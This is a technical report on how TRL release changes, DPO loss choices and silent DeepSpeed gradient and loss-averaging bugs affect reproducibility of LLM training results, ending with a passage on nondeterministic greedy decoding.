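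A researcher who runs an old script with a new release may get an error message. A run that finishes normally but produces a different model is worse for reproducibility.

### What the releases changed

The replacement of the PPO trainer is easy to notice because scripts written for the old trainer fail. In v0.12.0, the developers removed that trainer and gave its name to the rewritten one, previously called PPOv2, which takes different arguments. A researcher can install an old release or port the script, but the ported script trains with different PPO code. In v0.26.0, the developers moved PPO to an experimental part of the library with no promise of stability. TRL's stable part now covers SFT, reward models, DPO, GRPO and RLOO (a simpler relative of PPO), but not PPO itself, the algorithm used in the classic RLHF recipe.

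Most of the other changes in the table let an old script run to the end.

| Version and date | Trainer | Old behavior | New behavior | Evidence of an effect on results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0.7.11, February 2024 | DPO with the IPO loss | Faulty loss | Corrected loss | Developers cite experiments |
| v0.12.0, November 2024 | PPO | Original code | Rewritten code under the same name | Implied |
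| v0.12.0, November 2024 | DPO for mixture-of-experts models | Extra loss term always multiplied by 0 | Term counts | Implied |
| v0.12.0, November 2024 | DPO data preparation | User formats conversations | Trainer can format them; developers reorganized the code | Implied |
| Between v0.14.0 (January 2025) and July 2025 | GRPO | KL coefficient 0.04 | 0 | Implied |
| After v0.14.0, in at least two steps | GRPO | Loss averaged within each answer | Loss averaged over all tokens in a batch | Implied |
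| After v0.14.0 | GRPO | Sampling temperature 0.9 | 1.0 | Implied |
| v0.23.0, September 2025 | GRPO with vLLM | No correction for training-inference mismatch | Correction on by default | Implied |
| v0.26.0, December 2025 | Model loading | FP32 unless the user chose otherwise | Format "auto", normally the one stored with the model | Implied |

"Implied" means that the change alters the computation, but the release notes or documentation give no before-and-after result. Only the first row comes with a reference to experiments. IPO (identity preference optimization) is an alternative loss that users can select in the DPO trainer. *DPO important fixes*, the release notes for v0.7.11, report that results became consistent after the developers corrected the loss. Argilla's tutorial *RLHF and alternatives* had told readers to install TRL's development code to use IPO because of a discrepancy,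 probably the one fixed in v0.7.11. For a while, two people could both train with "TRL's IPO" and use different losses, depending on whether they had installed the latest release or the development code.

The third row shows a typical silent bug. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, and an extra loss term keeps it from overusing some of them. According to *Major and breaking changes*, the release notes for v0.12.0, the DPO trainer had always multiplied this term by zero, so it had no effect regardless of the user's settings. Four other trainers had the same bug.

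A new release can also introduce an error. In v0.23.0, the developers added the same kind of term to the SFT trainer. According to Hugging Face's *Releases*, they made a follow-up change in v0.23.1 because the loss from the transformers library already included the term. Anyone who trained a mixture-of-experts model on v0.23.0 with the new option therefore probably counted the term twice.

The new number format in the last row, BF16, could prevent small weight updates from taking effect. Near 0.01, BF16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, which is 0.000001 by default in GRPO. A step that small is lost to rounding when added to a weight of 0.01. Many setups avoid this by keeping a second copy of the weights in FP32, so the effect of the change depends on the rest of the stack.

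A release can change sampling settings even when its changelog is very short. The only change listed for v0.26.2 is that TRL now overrides the generation settings stored with a model. Before that, a script that sampled without vLLM could use a setting from the model's files that the researcher hadn't chosen.

### The defaults of the GRPO trainer

For alignment work, the most important default in the table is GRPO's KL coefficient, β. In Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for v0.14.0, it is 0.04. By July 2025 it was 0, and a script that never mentioned β had lost its KL penalty. TRL estimates the divergence for each token as

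r − log r − 1, where r = reference model's probability / policy's probability

If the policy doubles a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.20, r is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.19, which gives a penalty of 0.008 when multiplied by 0.04. If the policy cuts the probability from 0.10 to 0.01, r is 10, the estimate is 6.7 and the penalty is 0.27. Advantages in GRPO are typically around 1, so the old default penalized the policy weakly for making new behavior more likely and more strongly for making old behavior less likely. When β is 0, TRL does not load the reference model.

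Hugging Face justifies the new default by citing recent studies, such as *Open-Reasoner-Zero* and *DAPO*, in which GRPO-style training worked without the penalty. Those studies trained models to reason, usually with rewards based on checking a final answer. A learned reward model is easier to exploit. In two of the four 1-billion-parameter runs by Huang's team, the policy drifted into writing text without spaces between words even with a penalty. A default that works for mathematics may therefore work badly for RLHF, and a researcher who uses GRPO with a reward model has good reason to set β explicitly.

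The normalization of the loss determines how much each token counts. The formula in the v0.14.0 documentation averages over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers. If a batch consists of two answers to one prompt, of 100 and 900 tokens, each token has a weight of 1/200 in the short answer and 1/1,800 in the long one. The current default, named after DAPO, divides the loss by the number of tokens in the batch, so every token has a weight of 1/1,000. In this example, the old formula penalizes each token of a long bad answer only a ninth as much as each token of a short one, so training does little to keep bad answers short.

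TRL's default loss normalization for GRPO changed more than once. Safety's *Trl*, a copy of the release notes, lists a fix to the normalization in v0.16.0. A reply in the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero* gives the "bnpo" variant as the default, at a time when β was still 0.04. Mintlify's *grpo trainer*, a more recent guide, gives "dapo" as the default and advises against the original per-answer formula. A paper that reports "GRPO in TRL" without a version could be referring to any of these.

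Even runs that use the same named variant can optimize different objectives. In its instructions for the DAPO settings, Hugging Face notes that with gradient accumulation the loss is averaged over the tokens of each small batch, not over the whole accumulated batch. If a small batch holds only one answer, this gives the old per-answer average. Researchers usually choose the size of the small batches to fit their GPU's memory, so two labs with otherwise identical settings could weight long answers differently because one has smaller GPUs.

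An option meant to save time and memory can have a similar effect. Liger is a library of faster kernels that TRL users can switch on with one setting. In May 2026, kashif (2026), in *[GRPO] Match the Liger dapo/cispo/vespo normalizer to the non-Liger path*, a proposed change to TRL's code, reported that the Liger version of GRPO normalized three losses, including "dapo", differently from the standard version. The proposal had to wait for a new Liger release, so the fix depended on the version of a second library.

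The loss curve is a poor guide to any of this. Advantages in a group add up to zero, and before the first update on a batch all probability ratios are 1. With per-answer averaging, the reward part of the logged loss therefore cancels, leaving only β times the KL estimate. The forum reply gives this explanation to a user worried about a loss of zero. The gradients do not cancel, so the model still learns, even when β is 0 and the logged loss stays at zero throughout the run.

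A researcher can undo several of these changes by setting the old values for β, temperature and loss type in a new release, but old values can interact with new code. The mismatch correction in v0.23.0 compares the probabilities from vLLM with those from the trainer, but until v0.24.0, vLLM returned its probabilities without applying the sampling temperature. That makes no difference at the new default of 1.0. If a researcher keeps the old default of 0.9 for reproducibility, two tokens for which vLLM returns probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 have probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18 in the trainer. The correction would then introduce a small error by multiplying their losses by about 1.03 and 0.88, when both factors should be 1.

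### The DPO loss

DPO has no rollouts, so fewer pieces of software can disagree, but its loss is sensitive to how the code adds up probabilities. For each answer, the program computes a log-ratio, the policy's log-probability of the answer minus the reference model's:

log-ratio(y) = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

loss = −log σ( β · ( log-ratio(chosen) − log-ratio(rejected) ) )

This is the reward model's loss with β times the log-ratio in place of the score. It falls when the policy raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, compared with the reference model. Hugging Face notes that this usually happens because the rejected answer becomes less likely, not because the chosen one becomes more likely.

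The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so long answers tend to have larger log-ratios than short ones. Code that averages over tokens instead of summing computes a different loss from the same data. Suppose β is 0.1, the chosen answer has 40 tokens and a summed log-ratio of +2.0, and the rejected answer has 10 tokens and a summed log-ratio of −1.0.

| | Summed | Averaged by length |
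|---|---|---|
| Chosen log-ratio | 2.0 | 2.0 / 40 = 0.05 |
| Rejected log-ratio | −1.0 | −1.0 / 10 = −0.10 |
| β times the difference | 0.3 | 0.015 |
| Loss | 0.554 | 0.686 |
| Upward push on each chosen token | 0.043 | 0.0012 |
| Downward push on each rejected token | 0.043 | 0.0050 |

The last two rows give the size of the loss's derivative with respect to one token's log-probability. This size is the same for every token with sums, but averaging makes it much smaller, and four times as large for each token of the short rejected answer as for each token of the long chosen one. Raising β to 2 would restore the original value of the loss, but the four-to-one ratio would remain.

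Averaging over tokens is a legitimate choice, but it causes trouble when two programs both label their loss DPO and only one of them averages. Pietquin and Geist (2024) point out that supervised training typically averages over tokens, so its loss does not depend on length in the way DPO's does. SimPO (simple preference optimization), a later method, averages by design and also drops the reference model.

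This choice affects the IPO loss even more. The loss is the squared distance between the log-ratio difference and a target of 1/(2β), which is 5 when β is 0.1. In the example, the summed difference of 3 gives a loss of 4, while the averaged difference of 0.15 gives 23.5.

### Start tokens, templates, truncation and precision

Before the first update, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is exactly log 2 (about 0.693) for every pair. A different first value means that the program computes the two models' probabilities in different ways. Checking this value does not catch mistakes in the text itself, because both models receive the same wrong text.

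A doubled start token is one such mistake. Many models are designed for text that begins with one special token. A chat template, which turns a conversation into a single string, may already include this token, and the tokenizer or trainer may then add another. The start token is part of the prompt, so it adds no term to the loss. But the probability of every answer token depends on the tokens before it, so every term in both log-ratios can shift once training has begun. The finished model has also been trained on prompts with two start tokens, while the prompts it receives in use will usually have only one.

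Release notes show that responsibility for adding these tokens has changed between versions. Until v0.12.0, DPO users had to apply the chat template themselves; since then the trainer can do it. In the same release, the developers changed the KTO and BCO trainers, which add the start token themselves, to do so only if the tokenizer has one. They also made a helper function stop with an error if a model already has a chat template. In v0.25.0, they removed the code that set a chat template from the example scripts for trainers other than SFT. Anyone who trains a model from 2024 with the current example script should therefore compare the final token sequences as well as the settings.

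A changed template can also damage the answers. The code that v0.12.0 made unnecessary formatted the prompt alone, formatted the prompt and answer together, and then removed as many characters from the start of the second string as the first contained. This works only if the second string begins with the first. Suppose a new template adds ten characters after a prompt that awaits an answer, perhaps to open a reasoning section, but omits them from finished conversations. The code would then delete the first ten characters of both answers without warning.

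Tokenization can cause a similar problem. Some tokenizers, including Llama's, can split text differently when the prompt and answer are joined than when each is tokenized alone. Cerebras' *dpo data token generator* therefore tokenizes the joined text and takes the answer's tokens from the result. A program that tokenizes the two parts separately may get a different first token for the answer, with a different probability, which slightly changes the context for each later token.

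Truncation determines which tokens enter the sums. Mintlify's *dpo trainer* gives a default limit of 1,024 tokens and a rule that keeps the start of the text. With a prompt of 900 tokens and an answer of 300, this rule removes the last 176 tokens of the answer, including the token that marks its end. A rule that keeps the end of the text would remove the first 176 tokens of the prompt, which often contain instructions to the model. If the prompt alone fills the limit, the first rule leaves no answer tokens. Both log-ratios are then zero, the loss is 0.693, and the model learns nothing from the pair. According to the release notes for v0.12.0, the developers reorganized DPO's data processing. The notes do not describe any effect on ordinary datasets, so they are not enough on their own to establish whether an old script still trains on the same tokens.

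Numerical precision can affect the loss through the reference model. TRL can compute the reference probabilities once, store them and discard the model, which saves memory. If the policy later runs in another number format or with different kernels, the two halves of each log-ratio are computed differently. Suppose the mismatch raises the policy's log-probability by 0.01 on every token. The chosen answer in the example gains 0.4 and the rejected one gains 0.1, so the difference rises from 3.0 to 3.3 and the loss falls from 0.554 to 0.542. At the start of training, the same error would give a loss of 0.678 instead of 0.693, which the check would catch. The size of each update changes by less than 2%. Random rounding errors matter even less because they mostly cancel. For DPO, a precision mismatch is therefore a less likely explanation for a changed result than wrong text or a wrong sum.

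SimPO does not have the protection of a reference model. Its loss is

loss = −log σ( β · ( average log-probability of chosen − average log-probability of rejected ) − γ )

where γ is a margin the chosen answer should win by. Wrong text changes these averages from the first step, because there is no reference model whose probabilities shift along with the policy's. Typical values of β are also higher than in DPO, at 2 or more. TRL offers SimPO through its CPO trainer, which moved to the experimental part of the library in v0.26.0.

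### Comparing whole training runs

The most direct test of version effects would be to run one training script under two TRL releases, using the same data and hardware and several seeds, and compare the finished models. The release notes for the changes in the table describe no such test, and the "newest experiments" mentioned for IPO compare results after a fix.

An early comparison of libraries changed the precision and training method along with the library, so it could not isolate the library's effect. In *TRL/Original DPO*, a report on the experiment-tracking service Weights & Biases, a user compared the code published with the DPO paper to TRL's trainer. The original code did better, and the user called the difference "quite large". But the original code ran in FP32 with separate copies of the policy and the reference model, while TRL ran in BF16 with LoRA, a method that trains small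 added matrices instead of all the weights. The user suspected LoRA and planned more runs with other LoRA settings. The result is not evidence that TRL's DPO loss was faulty or that BF16 caused the difference.

Evidence from outside language models supports the general concern. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) compared libraries that implement the same reinforcement learning algorithm and found that differences in the code commonly caused discrepancies. The researchers reported problems to every library they tested, and they recommend that developers routinely compare their code with other implementations. A similar test for DPO could feed one saved batch of tokens and reference probabilities to two TRL releases and compare the losses and gradients. This would find a wrong sum or a changed truncation rule in minutes, but measuring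 how much the finished model changes would still take full training runs.

Zephyr shows why those runs need care. Hugging Face trained this 7-billion-parameter chat model with DPO in 2023 and published the recipe in its Alignment Handbook, a collection of training scripts built on TRL. The DPO paper had appeared that May, but Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that people took until about the fall to find data and settings that worked. So even with the same loss, the choice of settings could determine whether training succeeded.

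MT-Bench, the benchmark most associated with Zephyr, is also too coarse to detect a small version effect. It has 80 conversations, which GPT-4 grades. The Zephyr team published MT-Bench scores from experiments with many settings and up to three passes over the data. Interconnects' *RLHF progress* says that score variations of the size seen in those experiments are often thought to be noise. Anyone trying to reproduce Zephyr or SimPO therefore needs the exact package versions, the formatted text of a few training examples and results from several seeds before reading much into a gap in scores.

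### Why the developers keep changing things

TRL's developers know that their changes affect other people's results. In the v1.0 announcement, they write that a renamed argument or "a shifted default" could become "someone else's incident". They therefore divide the library into a stable part, which follows semantic versioning and so requires a new major version number for incompatible changes, and an experimental part, where methods can change at any time. They argue that without the experimental part they would have to either reject new methods or break their users' code whenever one turned out badly.

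Semantic versioning protects interfaces better than it protects results. A bug fix that leaves the interface compatible raises only the last part of the version number, even if it changes every model trained afterward. The IPO correction in v0.7.11 and the SFT loss fix in v0.23.1 therefore look like routine maintenance from their numbers. The move to v1.0 is not the biggest concern either, because the developers spread the incompatible changes across the earlier 0.x releases. Upgrading from the last of those to v1.0 requires little work, but a script from early 2025 has to be updated for many more changes.

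TRL's developers make a similar trade-off by deliberately copying code between trainers instead of sharing it. This helps keep a change to one method from accidentally altering another, but a bug can exist in several copies. For example, the developers needed separate fixes for DPO and for the other trainers that ignored the mixture-of-experts term.

The strongest argument for upgrading is that many changes are corrections. Staying on v0.7.10 keeps the faulty IPO loss, and staying on v0.11 keeps the missing mixture-of-experts term. Pinning a version is right for a rerun meant to reproduce the published result, errors included, but it is a poor basis for a new comparison. If a paper takes IPO's score from an old study and trains its own method on a current release, part of the difference may come from the bug. Training both methods on the same release is safer, though this only helps with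 errors in TRL itself, and the DeepSpeed bug was in a library that TRL uses.

The developers have also made versions easier to record. Since v0.12.0, a command prints the versions of TRL and the main related libraries, and models that users upload from TRL get a description page that lists the dependencies. The command did not print the vLLM version until v0.16.0, although the GRPO trainer could already use vLLM to sample rollouts.

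## Two silent bugs that weakened published baselines

The DeepSpeed bug distorted the results of a group of papers on reasoning models. In 2025, several teams published "mixed-policy" methods, which blend SFT on a stronger model's worked solutions with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. Developers usually run these two stages in sequence, but the teams reported that blending them worked better. In April 2026, Limozin and colleagues showed that two silent bugs had lowered the baseline scores in some of these papers. After they fixed both bugs, the ordinary sequence scored higher on mathematics than every mixed method they compared.

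### Gradients that never reached the optimizer

For a model with 7 billion parameters, Adam's two running averages and the FP32 copy of the weights that 16-bit training usually keeps take 84 gigabytes, more than an 80-gigabyte GPU can hold. DeepSpeed offers two remedies. The first is ZeRO, which has three stages. Stage 1 divides Adam's data among the GPUs, and according to DeepSpeed's documentation, stage 2 also divides the gradients and stage 3 the weights. The second is offloading, which keeps Adam's data in the computer's main memory and has the CPU compute the update.

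Gradient accumulation saves more memory by splitting each batch into micro-batches. With offloading, the summed gradients must be copied from the GPU to the CPU before the update. The faulty code copied only the first micro-batch's gradients. The GPU accumulated the rest correctly, but the optimizer never received them.

The table follows one weight through an update with four micro-batches. The numbers are invented. Each contribution is already divided by four, so the correct sum is the average gradient.

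| Micro-batch | Contribution to the gradient | Held for the optimizer, with the bug | Held for the optimizer, after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 2 | +0.15 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| 3 | +0.10 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| 4 | +0.10 | −0.05 | +0.30 |

The correct gradient of +0.30 pushes the weight down. The faulty gradient of −0.05 pushes it slightly up, because the first micro-batch's gradient happened to have the opposite sign from the other three.

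The faulty gradients are also smaller on average, but this probably matters little, since Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. The lost data are more likely to do harm. With four micro-batches, the GPU processes every example, but the model learns from only a quarter of them in each pass. If the program reshuffles the data between passes, about 42% of the examples (0.75³) would contribute nothing in three passes. The share of data lost grows with the number of micro-batches, so a lab with fewer or smaller GPUs would lose more to the same bug.

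DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, from September 2024, introduced the bug while fixing an earlier one in the same code. It describes a counter that should have numbered four micro-batches 0, 1, 2, 3 but ran from 1 to 4 during the first update, and the program copied gradients at the wrong steps. Going back to a version from before this change therefore replaces one accumulation error with another. Someone pointed out the new error in a comment on the change, as DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm* acknowledges, but it stayed in the library for about a year and a half.

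The bug affected runs that used ZeRO stage 1 or 2, offloaded the optimizer and had more than one micro-batch per update. Users could choose these settings through the training libraries TRL, OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory. The bug did not affect runs that kept the optimizer on the GPU, or runs in verl, which uses PyTorch's FSDP instead of ZeRO.

Users can make a similar mistake in their own code. *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026) reports that the training code for Moto, a robot model, clears the accumulated gradient just before the last micro-batch. As a result, each update in Moto's published run drew 512 samples but learned from only 128. The researchers confirmed the fault on a toy model, but not with Moto's developers. When they rebuilt the experiment, they matched the published run's effective training by making correct updates on 128 samples. This used a quarter of the data and cut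 the compute for that stage of training by about a factor of four.

### Averages of averages

The second bug concerns the loss that SFT minimizes. This should be the average over all answer tokens in the batch. Suppose one micro-batch has 10 answer tokens with a loss of 2.0 each, and another has 90 with a loss of 1.0 each:

correct loss = (10 × 2.0 + 90 × 1.0) / 100 = 1.1

A program that averages within each micro-batch and then averages the results gets:

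faulty loss = (2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.5

The bug changes the gradients as well as the reported number. Every token should have a weight of 1/100, but the faulty version gives each token a weight of 1/20 in the short micro-batch and 1/180 in the long one. Tokens in the short micro-batch therefore count nine times as much.

As with TRL's DAPO setting, the weights depend on how the program splits the batch, so two runs with the same data and total batch size can minimize different losses.

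Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) dates the discovery of the gradient accumulation error to 2021. Benjamin Marie rediscovered it in October 2024 while training with Hugging Face's software. The Unsloth developers kept the total batch size at 16 and varied how they split it, and more micro-batches always gave a higher training loss. Accumulating in FP32 made no difference, which counted against rounding, the cause some people had suggested. When the developers removed the division by token counts, the loss curves matched, which showed that the error was in the averaging. Hugging Face corrected its trainers the same month.

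Unsloth's proof that the faulty loss is always higher than the correct one assumes that every text has the same total loss, so that short texts have a higher loss per token. If the 10 tokens in the example had a loss of 1.0 and the other 90 had a loss of 2.0, the faulty average would still be 1.5, but the correct one would be 1.9. Checking only for losses that are too high could therefore miss the bug.

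The same error arises between GPUs when each one averages over its own tokens. The fix is to count the tokens on all GPUs first, then have each GPU divide its summed loss by that total and multiply by the number of GPUs. With the two micro-batches on two GPUs, the first gets 20/100 × 2 = 0.4 and the second gets 90/100 × 2 = 1.8. Averaging across GPUs as usual then gives 1.1.

Limozin and colleagues trace the error to pretraining programs, which pack texts together so that every GPU has the same number of tokens. Averaging the averages is correct in that case, but in SFT the answers vary in length, so nearly every update is slightly wrong. OpenRLHF, LLaMA-Factory and early versions of verl all had the error, and verl's developers fixed it in November 2025. NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL* now warns about it with an example of 10 and 6 tokens.

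A user can still reintroduce the error with a custom loss function. According to Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, the current trainer divides the loss by the number of target tokens across all micro-batches, but a custom loss function has to accept that count and use it. Otherwise the trainer divides by the number of micro-batches.

### Separating the two effects

To measure each bug's effect, Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They ran SFT in OpenRLHF in four versions: with both bugs, with each bug fixed alone, and with both fixed. As an independent check, they ran the same SFT in verl. They used three seeds for each version.

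| Software | Average on six benchmarks | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF, both bugs | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| OpenRLHF, averaging fixed | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| OpenRLHF, optimizer fixed | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| OpenRLHF, both fixed | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| verl | 53.8 | 0.1 |

Whether a gap exceeds seed noise depends on its standard error. With three runs on each side and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, this is

standard error of the difference = √( (s₁² + s₂²) / 3 )

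For the optimizer fix alone, the standard error is √((0.64 + 0.16) / 3) = 0.52. With so few runs, a difference must be at least about three times its standard error to be significant at the usual 95% level. The design gives two estimates of each bug's effect, one with the other bug present and one without it.

| Fix | State of the other bug | Gain in points | Standard error | Gain divided by standard error |
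|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | Present | 5.1 | 0.52 | 9.9 |
| Optimizer | Fixed | 4.9 | 0.53 | 9.2 |
| Averaging | Present | 0.8 | 0.70 | 1.2 |
| Averaging | Fixed | 0.6 | 0.26 | 2.3 |

The optimizer bug's effect is much larger than seed noise, and the two estimates agree. Three seeds are enough to detect an effect this large, though they give only a rough estimate of the spread. The calculation assumes that the standard deviations were computed with the number of runs minus one in the denominator. If the denominator was three instead, the standard errors should be 22% larger, and the first ratio falls from 9.9 to 8.1.

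The gain from fixing the averaging alone is indistinguishable from noise. The paper calls the further gain of 0.6 points measurable, but it is also less than twice its standard error, the usual threshold. Combining the two estimates gives a gain of 0.7 points with a standard error of 0.37, which still falls short of that threshold. The averaging bug may well have lowered the scores a little, but these runs do not establish that it did.

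The training curves show the averaging bug more clearly than the scores do. In the faulty program, the loss jumped around from one update to the next, and fixing the averaging removed most of this variation. The optimizer bug instead shifted the average loss and made the gradients look much too small. Only the version with both fixes matched verl's loss curve.

### Faulty baselines and unaffected methods

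The optimizer bug affected only the baseline side of the comparison. The teams had built their mixed methods in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, while some of the SFT baselines came from OpenRLHF or LLaMA-Factory. Part of the new methods' apparent advantage therefore came from the bug lowering baseline scores. A bug that lowered every score by a similar amount might have left the ranking intact. The averaging bug was less confined to the baselines, because early versions of verl also had it.

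The next table gives Limozin and colleagues' account of the five methods they compared. The scores are the ones the original teams published, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | How it mixes the stages | Problem with the SFT baseline | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | Adds expert solutions to the model's own rollouts | OpenRLHF with both bugs | 50.1 |
| ReLIFT | Alternates between the two kinds of training | LLaMA-Factory; the team did not release its exact settings | None for all six |
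| Prefix-RFT | Starts an answer with part of an expert solution | Taken from LUFFY | 51.8 |
| SRFT | Adds the two losses in every batch | Learning rate ten times lower than LUFFY's | 53.2 |
| HPT | Uses SFT when all rollouts fail, GRPO otherwise | Unknown; the paper does not describe the setup | 52.7 |

The evidence is therefore strongest for LUFFY and Prefix-RFT. For ReLIFT and HPT, it depends on the assumption that the teams used the same affected setup.

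With correct software, SFT followed by 500 steps of GRPO scored 57.0, compared with 53.2 for SRFT, the best published mixed method. SFT alone scored 52.2, higher than LUFFY or Prefix-RFT. (The same SFT model scored 53.8 in verl above, on a set of benchmarks that had one on general knowledge in place of one on mathematics.) But on three benchmarks outside mathematics, SRFT's published average of 62.5 was higher than the corrected baseline's 59.9.

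The full sequence, which scored 57.0, also took more computing than the mixed methods. By the paper's formulas, it needs about 14 × 10^19 arithmetic operations, against 6.7 × 10^19 for LUFFY and 8.8 × 10^19 for ReLIFT. A shortened version, with 50 steps of GRPO at a higher learning rate, makes a fairer comparison. It needed only 3.6 × 10^19 operations and still reached 55.6.

Limozin and colleagues also reimplemented LUFFY and ReLIFT in a recent version of verl, with one seed each because the runs were expensive. LUFFY scored 46.3, nearly 4 points below its published score. Chance, the evaluation or a flaw in the new code could explain the gap, so the published score is the safer comparison. The corrected baseline beats the published score by 6.9 points and the reimplementation by 10.7.

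SRFT's baseline was weak because of an ordinary tuning choice rather than a bug. The paper reports a learning rate of 5 × 10^−6 and batches of 128, while LUFFY used 5 × 10^−5 and batches of 64. When Limozin's group repeated SFT in working software, the average on the first set of benchmarks was 48.3 with SRFT's settings and 53.8 with LUFFY's. SRFT's settings therefore lowered the average by 5.5 points, about as much as the DeepSpeed bug did. With the better settings, SRFT's lead over SFT fell from 7.6 points to 2.1.

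SRFT has become hard to check. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) reports that the link to SRFT's code has expired and that training collapses in the version included in HPT's code. A smaller model that the SRFT team released did much worse than the paper's method, perhaps because of a low learning rate.

The corrected baseline's lead was much larger on Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model with less mathematics in its training. SFT followed by GRPO scored 43.7 on five benchmarks, while HPT, the best mixed method, scored 21.5. Most of that gap is weak evidence about the bugs, because it compares two training methods rather than two versions of DeepSpeed. After SFT, the Llama model solved about 60% of the training problems at the start of reinforcement learning. Under LUFFY and ReLIFT it started near zero and never passed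 30%, so it had few correct answers to learn from. The prompts also differed. The published scores for HPT, SRFT and Prefix-RFT come from a simplified prompt, which earlier teams had adopted because Llama seemed unable to follow the full one. The correctly trained model followed the full prompt without trouble, so faulty SFT may have caused the apparent limitation.

These results overturn the published comparisons, but none of these papers tested whether mixed training could help a model that has already had proper SFT. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) accepts that such comparisons are sensitive to how researchers implement SFT and that the ordinary sequence is a strong baseline. It also finds that too much SFT can leave a model unable to improve much in reinforcement learning, so the baseline depends on when SFT stops.

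### Finding silent bugs by comparing programs

Comparison exposed both bugs. To check the optimizer fix, Limozin's group compared runs of the faulty program, the repaired one, OpenRLHF with the optimizer on the GPU, and verl. The average loss and gradient size matched across the last three but differed in the faulty program. The easiest of these tests is turning off offloading, which should change the speed and memory use but barely affect the result.

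Developers found two more gradient bugs in DeepSpeed this way. DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step* addresses a bug in programs that compute several gradients per update while the number of micro-batches is set to one. With offloading, DeepSpeed kept only the last gradient. On a small test network, the weights differed from those in a run without offloading by up to 0.002, twice the learning rate, before the fix and by less than 0.00000001 after it. The developer added automated tests for this bug and for the one that Limozin's group had fixed.

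DeepSpeed's *Fix BF16_Optimizer last-microbatch grad leak under ZeRO-1* describes a bug that occurred even without offloading. When a BF16 model accumulated its gradients in FP32 under ZeRO stage 1, DeepSpeed averaged the gradients across GPUs before adding those from the last micro-batch. Each GPU then updated its share of the weights using its own gradient for that micro-batch instead of the average. The developer trained a small model twice for ten updates, with the same seed and total batch size, using 16 micro-batches per GPU in one run and 4 in the other. The two losses should have matched.

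| Software | Loss with 16 micro-batches | Loss with 4 micro-batches |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed with the bug | 6.896 | 6.999 |
| PyTorch without DeepSpeed | 6.9035 | 6.9037 |
| DeepSpeed after the fix | 6.9057 | 6.9059 |

This test took two GPUs and ten updates, far less than the training runs whose results such a bug could spoil.

Two correct programs can produce slightly different results. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that DeepSpeed under ZeRO accumulated gradients in BF16 in its setup, while Hugging Face's Accelerate library without DeepSpeed uses FP32. Small differences like this are normal rounding. In Limozin's final comparison, the repaired OpenRLHF and verl differed by 0.2 points, or about 1.5 standard errors, which is compatible with chance.

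Agreement between programs is weaker evidence of correctness when they share code or conventions. In early 2025, OpenRLHF, LLaMA-Factory and verl all averaged the loss incorrectly, so a comparison among them could have missed the error. Splitting the same batch in different ways and comparing the results would have revealed the error in any one of them.

### Preference tuning and the state of the fixes

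The measured effects come from SFT on mathematics with one 7-billion-parameter model, but preference tuning was exposed to the optimizer bug too. OpenRLHF's *Supervised & Preference Training (SFT / RM / DPO)* covers trainers for SFT, reward models and DPO that share the same DeepSpeed options, so a team that used the affected settings for any of them lost gradients in the same way. The 5-point loss can't be assumed to apply to reward models or DPO, however. DPO typically uses a much lower learning rate and fewer passes over the data, and it is unclear from the SFT runs whether this makes it more or less sensitive to the bug. Finding out would require repeating the experiment with DPO or reward models, using several seeds and evaluating the behavior that the training is meant to change.

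The averaging bug should matter less in DPO and reward model training. The standard losses there average over pairs of answers, not tokens, so weighting micro-batches equally is correct when they contain the same number of pairs.

Whether a paper was exposed often depends on one line in a settings file. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* ran DPO under ZeRO stage 2 with DeepSpeed 0.15.4, a version from the affected period, so its exposure depends on whether it offloaded the optimizer. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning in several European languages, was affected by neither bug. Its appendix reports that training used TRL 0.28.0, ZeRO stage 2 with offloading turned off, and a version of Hugging Face's transformers library released after the averaging fix.

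DeepSpeed's release notes list the optimizer fix and the two later gradient fixes under v0.19.0, so users of v0.18.9 or earlier need to upgrade or keep the optimizer on the GPU. Limozin's group also submitted a fix for the averaging bug to OpenRLHF, but when the paper appeared, the developers had not merged it and LLaMA-Factory still had the error. The teams behind the five mixed methods do not appear to have replied publicly.

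## Scoring the same model with different software

Even with the weights fixed, a model's test score can change with the inference engine, the GPU, the number of prompts in a batch, the chat template, and the second model that many evaluations use as a judge.

### Why temperature zero does not repeat

Evaluators often set the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely next token. This method, greedy decoding, involves no random sampling, but the same prompt still often gives different text on a shared server. The batch size changes with the server's load, which causes rounding differences that can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first.

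Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model wrote 1,000 tokens each time and produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

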